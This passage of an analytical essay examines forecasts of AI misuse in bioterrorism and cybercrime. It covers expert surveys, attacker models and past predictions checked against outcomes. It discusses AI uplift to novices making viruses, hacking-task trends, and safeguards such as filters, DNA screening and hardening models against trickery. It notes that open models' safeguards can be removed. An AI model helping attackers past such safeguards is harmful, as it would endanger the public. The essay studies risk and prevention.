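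The human experts' discussion may be more valuable than their numerical estimates. Some argued that AI would bring in new ransomware gangs. Others replied that the main barrier to entry isn't technical, since one large ransomware service required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would attack more often. AI could speed up the technical work that takes most of the gangs' time, but more attacks would attract more police attention. Investigators can look for evidence on both questions, for example by counting new gangs.

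### A survey on epidemics

In biology there are far fewer attacks to count, so estimates depend even more on judgement. In 2025 Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how the answer would change if AI gained certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

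| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row include keeping the most capable models closed, making them harder to trick, and requiring DNA synthesis companies to check their customers and orders. Together these measures remove almost nine-tenths of the estimated increase. This is the survey's most useful result for governments because it suggests that experts consider the added risk largely preventable.

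The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The danger should be far greater if half of all non-experts could make live influenza virus than if an AI had merely done well on a test, yet the median expert's estimate was slightly lower for the influenza condition. The difference of a quarter of a percentage point may be noise, but the estimates suggest that the experts meant "several times worse than now" in both cases and did not work through what each condition would mean.

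OpenAI's o3 met the condition in the second row by April 2025, though most of the experts hadn't expected AI to do so until after 2030. Taken literally, the survey therefore puts the current risk at 1.5% a year. But the experts were estimating the risk in a world where AI had improved much faster than they expected, so some of the increase may reflect other abilities they thought AI would have by then, not just the one test score.

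*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase by another method, combining historical cases with expert judgement. It assumes that AI lets an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Hong's trial, which tested less qualified people on harmless tasks, suggests that a gain as large as 10 percentage points was unlikely with the models of mid-2025. The estimate of 12,000 deaths also depends on assuming that the average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people. If it killed 100,000, the same increase of 0.85 percentage points would mean 850 additional expected deaths a year.

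### Amateurs, insiders and states

A single figure for the risk also doesn't show who the attackers are. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compared attackers with few resources to those with many. In their model, an attacker has to pass a chain of steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. More powerful attackers have a better chance at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

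The result depends on the length of the chain. To see why, suppose that a million amateurs, 1,000 skilled insiders and ten states all want to carry out an attack, and that their chances at each step are 1%, 30% and 90%. These numbers are invented, and the expected numbers of successes are:

| Steps in the chain | Amateurs | Insiders | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 8 | 7 |
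| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.7 | 5 |

States are the main danger when an attack takes six steps, but amateurs are when it takes only two. *Who Should We Fear More* likewise concludes that a powerful attacker is the most likely culprit if an event occurs, but that weaker attackers can quickly become more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most.

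AI could change the outcome without removing any steps. If it raised the amateurs' chance of success at each of four steps from 1% to 5%, their expected successes would rise from 0.01 to about 6, nearly as many as the states'. The full increase requires AI to help with every step. If it helped with only three, the figure would be about 1.

Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson showed that weak attackers make up most of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of their main conclusion. The confusion is understandable, because their model can produce either result depending on the number of steps in an attack, and nobody knows the right number. Leitenberg counted five things a group must master, but another analyst could split one of them in two. That change alone would make amateurs look less dangerous, unless the analyst also adjusted the chances of success at each step.

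The model also has to assume how many people in each group want to attack. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology is hard to use, and that many people would try if it became easy. If so, the number of attackers would grow as AI made attacks easier, and a model that kept that number fixed would understate AI's effect. The failures of Aum and al-Qaeda show that a lack of ability held back some people who wanted such weapons, but they don't show how many others would try if there were an easier method.

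Chan and colleagues recommend modelling uplift separately for each kind of attacker. A lone attacker mainly gains information, while a group can pool its skills to act on it. A state gains proportionally less, but even a small improvement could have greater consequences. Insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider, so safeguards built into an AI model do less to prevent their attacks.

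### How far to trust the experts

Many of the 46 experts will have read the same papers and attended the same workshops, so they provide less evidence than 46 independent experts would. If the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 46 estimates would be about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Five characters played by the same AI model probably have even more in common.

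One worry in biosecurity spread in this way. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* traces the idea that amateurs would soon engineer organisms at home from a 2003 article, which began "The advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off." Other writers took it up, including a respected weapons expert whose own article drew 96 citations. Someone surveying the field a few years later could have mistaken these repeated claims for many separate judgements. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* adds that discussions of the risks routinely turn to such outsiders, although the main suspect in the anthrax letters worked in a government laboratory.

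Experts don't rate every danger in their field as high. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, both experts and forecasters considered biological weapons and engineered diseases less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons. Experts who share a source can also all underestimate a danger, as American analysts did when they relied on the same surveys of Soviet uranium.

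Forecasters normally check their accuracy by comparing their forecasts with what happens, but for epidemics this takes far too long. About 190 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the record favoured a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by ten to one. Cybercrime gives much better feedback because it happens every day. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that the institute asked to predict financial losses from cybercrime. Those forecasters can learn from their errors.

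Precise results can also hide how uncertain the inputs were. In the ransomware example, the usual best estimate is 2,000 attempts a year. But the plausible number of groups runs from 1 to 40 and the number of attempts per group from 75 to 500, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 a year. The extremes are unlikely because both inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction.

Extrapolation makes the problem worse. One of the models in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a pattern from past terrorism to estimate the chance that a biological or chemical attack kills more than five billion people:

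$$(5{,}000{,}000{,}000)^{-0.5} \approx 0.000014$$

The exponent of 0.5 comes from attacks that killed far fewer people. An exponent of 0.6 would make the estimate about nine times lower, and 0.4 would make it about nine times higher. There are too few serious attacks on record to distinguish between these exponents reliably.

### The case for writing numbers down

Modellers know about most of these problems. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and list more than a dozen weaknesses, but they argue that leaving the estimates unstated is worse. A company that releases a model because the added risk seems "acceptable" has also assumed something about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, but nobody can check those assumptions if the company never states them. Once the numbers are public, a critic who thinks there are 300 ransomware affiliates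 rather than 700 can change that entry and see whether the conclusion still holds. The nuclear and aviation industries moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment for similar reasons, and took decades to do it well.

I think this is a good reason to publish the inputs, but it doesn't make the total reliable. Nuclear engineers could test valves and pumps thousands of times, but any estimate of how many people would start an epidemic if they could is close to a guess. A regulator who adopted a limit such as 1% a year would also give companies a reason to search for inputs that produced 0.9%.

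Risk models can be more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating total harm, because some of the worst guesses cancel out. Suppose one safeguard halves the chance that an attack succeeds and another cuts it by a tenth. As long as neither changes how many groups try, the first prevents five times as much harm whether there are ten ransomware groups or forty. A company can therefore choose between them without knowing the number of groups, but it needs at least a rough estimate to decide whether the AI model is safe enough to release with either one.

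## Predictions about AI misuse compared with what happened

Since 2019, companies, researchers and forecasters have made claims about AI misuse, and later events or measurements have tested some of the narrower ones. A forecast about an epidemic in 2028 can't be checked yet. A claim can be wrong about what AI can do, whether and how attackers use it, or how much damage follows.

| Claim | Date | What happened | Error concerned |
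|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 is too risky to release in full | February 2019 | Full release in November, with no strong evidence of misuse by then | The model and the attackers |
| AI fakes may disrupt elections | January 2024 | Many fakes, little measurable effect | The harm |
| AI will lift novices' success in the laboratory from 12% to 27% | 2025 | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it | The model's help to novices |
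| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | April 2025 | Paper withdrawn | The attackers |
| AI will match the best virologists on a test only after 2030 | By early 2025 | Matched by April 2025 | The model |
| The length of hacking tasks AI can do doubles every 8 months | November 2025 | 4.7 months, then faster | The model |
| AI may enable many more people to carry out biological attacks in two to three years | July 2023 | Disputed | Disputed |

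These are well-known cases, so the number of claims that erred in each direction says little about how often such claims are wrong.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

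The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as a way to create examples for handling riskier research later.

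OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In August it said it might change its plan to release the full model if people misused the version then available, which was about half the size. In November it released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no instances of this. At the company's request, researchers at Cornell University had also surveyed readers, who rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

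The finding on misuse is weaker evidence about the full model than it seems, because the public had never had access to that model. The half-size version had been available for only about three months. OpenAI also conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

According to OpenAI's announcement, getting a good sample took a few tries, and even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. This may explain why attackers weren't keen, since a spammer who can copy old messages for free gains little from a program whose output needs sorting. By 2026, company records described phishing, fake accounts and fake news sites made with much better models. OpenAI had named the right kinds of misuse years before its models were good enough to make them worthwhile, but it gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the warning more exactly.

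### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum was particularly worried about AI and that year's many elections. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

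AI fakes appeared during elections in many countries, but studies found little sign that they changed the results. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably altered the American presidential election, partly because there was too little data on how it affected voters. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections. That figure leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number.

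Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had both worked on the marginal-risk framework, examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections to see what AI had added. They judged that half had no deceptive purpose, and thought the makers of the rest could have produced something similar without AI at little cost.

People who warned about AI fakes were right that AI could clone a politician's voice and that somebody would try it. They overestimated how much a new kind of fake would add to the mislabelled videos and crude edits that were already plentiful. These studies could still have missed a small effect. The 2024 record is also a poor guide to the effect of chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested such chatbots with better models.

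### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Before the results of Hong's trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts of how many novices would finish all three core tasks:

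| | Internet only | With AI | Implied gain | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The overall forecast for people without AI could have been right, since with five successes among 76 people, the true rate is plausibly anywhere from about 3% to 15%. For people with AI, the range is about 2% to 13%, so the overall forecast of 27% was far too high, and even the superforecasters' 16% was above the range.

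The virologists' predictions of success rates were the least accurate, but they implied the smallest relative gain. Their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks by pooling all their data. The virologists mainly misjudged the novices, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard they once found work that is now routine. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

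Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Nine raised their estimate, 30 kept it and 26 lowered it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change after such a large forecasting error, but the forecasters seem to have seen laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. Their median estimate of the risk would rise to just 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

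The forecasters also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only exactly five successes would fall in that range, and the chance of that would be less than one in five even if the true rate were 7%. The forecasters' close agreement therefore doesn't show that their forecasts were precise. They may also have overcorrected for their last mistake, as American analysts did after the Soviet atomic test.

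### The 80% ransomware claim

The most precise claim about criminals' use of AI had the weakest support. In April 2025, researchers from MIT Sloan, a business school, and the security company Safe Security wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Their paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), covered attacks in 2023 and 2024.

They had records of 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to groups they labelled as AI users. The attacks by the eight groups they listed add up to exactly 2,272, so they counted every attack by a labelled group, even without evidence that the attack used AI. By this method, if a gang once asked a chatbot to translate an email, all its attacks would count as AI-driven.

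Even the labels were doubtful. For four of the groups, including the largest, the paper's list cites advisories from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025) pointed out that none of these advisories mentions AI. Without those four groups, the share falls from 81% to 20%. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, the list cites a web page whose title describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which was after the period studied. Excluding Akira as well reduces the share to 9%.

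In September, Sivesind (2025) nevertheless repeated the figure in *When Ransomware Meets AI* as the share of attacks "powered by artificial intelligence". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then publicly criticized the MIT Sloan paper. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website and said it was preparing a revised version. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont wrote that firms that investigate attacks trace them to familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

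His evidence shows how attackers got in, so it doesn't rule out AI use at other stages. Someone who enters with a stolen password could still use a chatbot to negotiate the ransom. The true share of attackers who used AI is unknown, and even if the 80% figure were sound, it wouldn't show how much AI helped them.

### Progress faster than expected

Estimates of what models can do, by contrast, have tended to be too low. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI dates that estimate to November 2025. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

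The length of these tasks would quadruple in 16 months at the November rate, but in a little over nine months at the February rate. A company that planned its defences around the November rate would have had almost seven months less to prepare than it expected.

AISI had warned against reading its trends as forecasts, so the error lay with anyone who extended them into the future. Faster progress also did not strictly contradict AISI's eight-month figure, which it had called an upper bound.

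The newer figures are uncertain too. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show how much longer a task it could manage. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, so the results understate what the models could do with more. None of these figures measures how many people hack or how much damage they do.

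Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey made a larger error about biology, where o3 matched top virologists more than five years earlier than most of them expected. Part of the error was that they underestimated existing models. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist had come out in February 2024.

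Experts underestimated how well AI would score on tests and overestimated how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. Neither error alone is enough to show that they are complacent or alarmist.

The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The experts in the earlier one expected AI's success on the virology test to raise the risk of an epidemic fivefold. Yet some months after that success, and before they had seen the trial's results, the forecasters in Parry's survey still gave the old figure of 0.3%. They were a different group, with a larger share of superforecasters, which may explain some of the gap. People may also have stopped treating the test as a sign of danger once AI had passed it. That would be reasonable if they had learned something about the test, but not if they had just got used to the result.

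### Amodei's warning to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that making biological weapons takes some knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks" (Reuters, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, 2023). The Washington Times (2023) reports that Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts. Amodei said the AI of the time could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably.

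He then extrapolated to the systems expected in two to three years. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he saw "a substantial risk" that they would "fill in all the missing pieces", enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* shortened this to a fear that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years", omitting the later end of his range.

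The period Amodei named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Nobody has publicly reported a large AI-assisted biological attack. But he was describing what AI might enable, and so few people could attempt such an attack that a year without one was likely whether he was right or wrong.

People who think the record supports him can point to the virology scores and to Zhang's novices, who did far better on written biology problems with AI. UK AISI found that non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as almost five times more likely, but a ratio of odds is different from a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about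 34% succeeded with AI, or 3.4 times the rate.

Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI said it aimed to publish more of its research on laboratory work, which would let outsiders judge how much AI had contributed.

Sceptics can point to Hong's trial, which found little uplift using models from the very start of the period Amodei's prediction covered. UK AISI likewise found that the models it tested up to October 2025 struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA) from start to finish.

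Those models clearly did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices, so the early end of Amodei's range looks wrong for novices. The later end is still unresolved because of a lack of bench trials with newer models, or with trained biologists, who might need fewer pieces filled in.

### "Cannot rule out" and "shown"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online, as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

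In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability in its framework. In September it gave Astra that rating and described the hacking abilities behind it. With that rating, OpenAI claimed to have shown the capability, but it made the judgement itself, and the rating does not show that anyone used Astra to cause harm.

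In Hong's trial, for example, the confidence interval included gains both above and below 5 percentage points. A company with a danger threshold of 5 points could truthfully have said that it couldn't rule out a dangerous gain, and a critic could truthfully have answered that nobody had shown one.

The absence of an attack doesn't show that a precautionary rating was wrong. If a company added safeguards whenever it saw a 10% chance that a model had crossed a capability threshold, about nine in ten of those decisions would turn out to be unnecessary. The policy could still be right if failing to add needed safeguards might kill thousands. But the company should publish the 10% estimate, because "cannot rule out" could describe a chance of 1% or 60%.

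METR argues that companies should have tested safeguards ready by the time a trial shows that a model needs them, because the filters now used against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using filters early also lets a company reduce the number of harmless scientific questions they block.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A correct warning can look false because people acted on it. If Anthropic's safeguards had made someone give up on a biological weapon in 2025, the public record might look the same as if that person had never existed. But anyone who issued a mistaken warning can also claim that precautions prevented an attack, so the absence of an attack can't show whether a warning was correct.

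Tests with the safeguards off can partly settle why a predicted attack did not happen. Hong's trial was run this way, so the companies' filters can't explain its result. If people gain little even from an unprotected model, the warning was wrong about the model, at least for that task and those people. If they gain a lot and no attacks follow, either the safeguards are working or few people want to attack.

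Open models can help separate those two explanations, because they catch up with closed models within months and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, their developers can't withdraw them. Suppose an open model matches the closed model that prompted a warning, and users can easily remove the open model's safeguards. If the predicted kind of fraud then rises sharply, the warning was probably right and the closed model's safeguards had been preventing the fraud. If fraud doesn't rise for years, those safeguards are a poor explanation for why it hadn't risen earlier.

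Epidemics are too rare for predictions about them to be usefully compared with what happened. Companies could learn more by asking investigators to find out whether the users whose requests they block had laboratory experience, materials or helpers. Finding a few users with all three would be good evidence that the safeguards had stopped something serious, while finding hundreds of curious students would suggest that they hadn't.

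Fraud is common enough to study with a direct experiment. A company with a new filter against scam messages could switch it on for a random half of its accounts for a month, then compare how many scams investigators traced to each half. Some criminals would move to unfiltered accounts, which would make the filter look better than it was. The company could reduce this problem by assigning linked accounts to the same half, though it would miss links that criminals had hidden.
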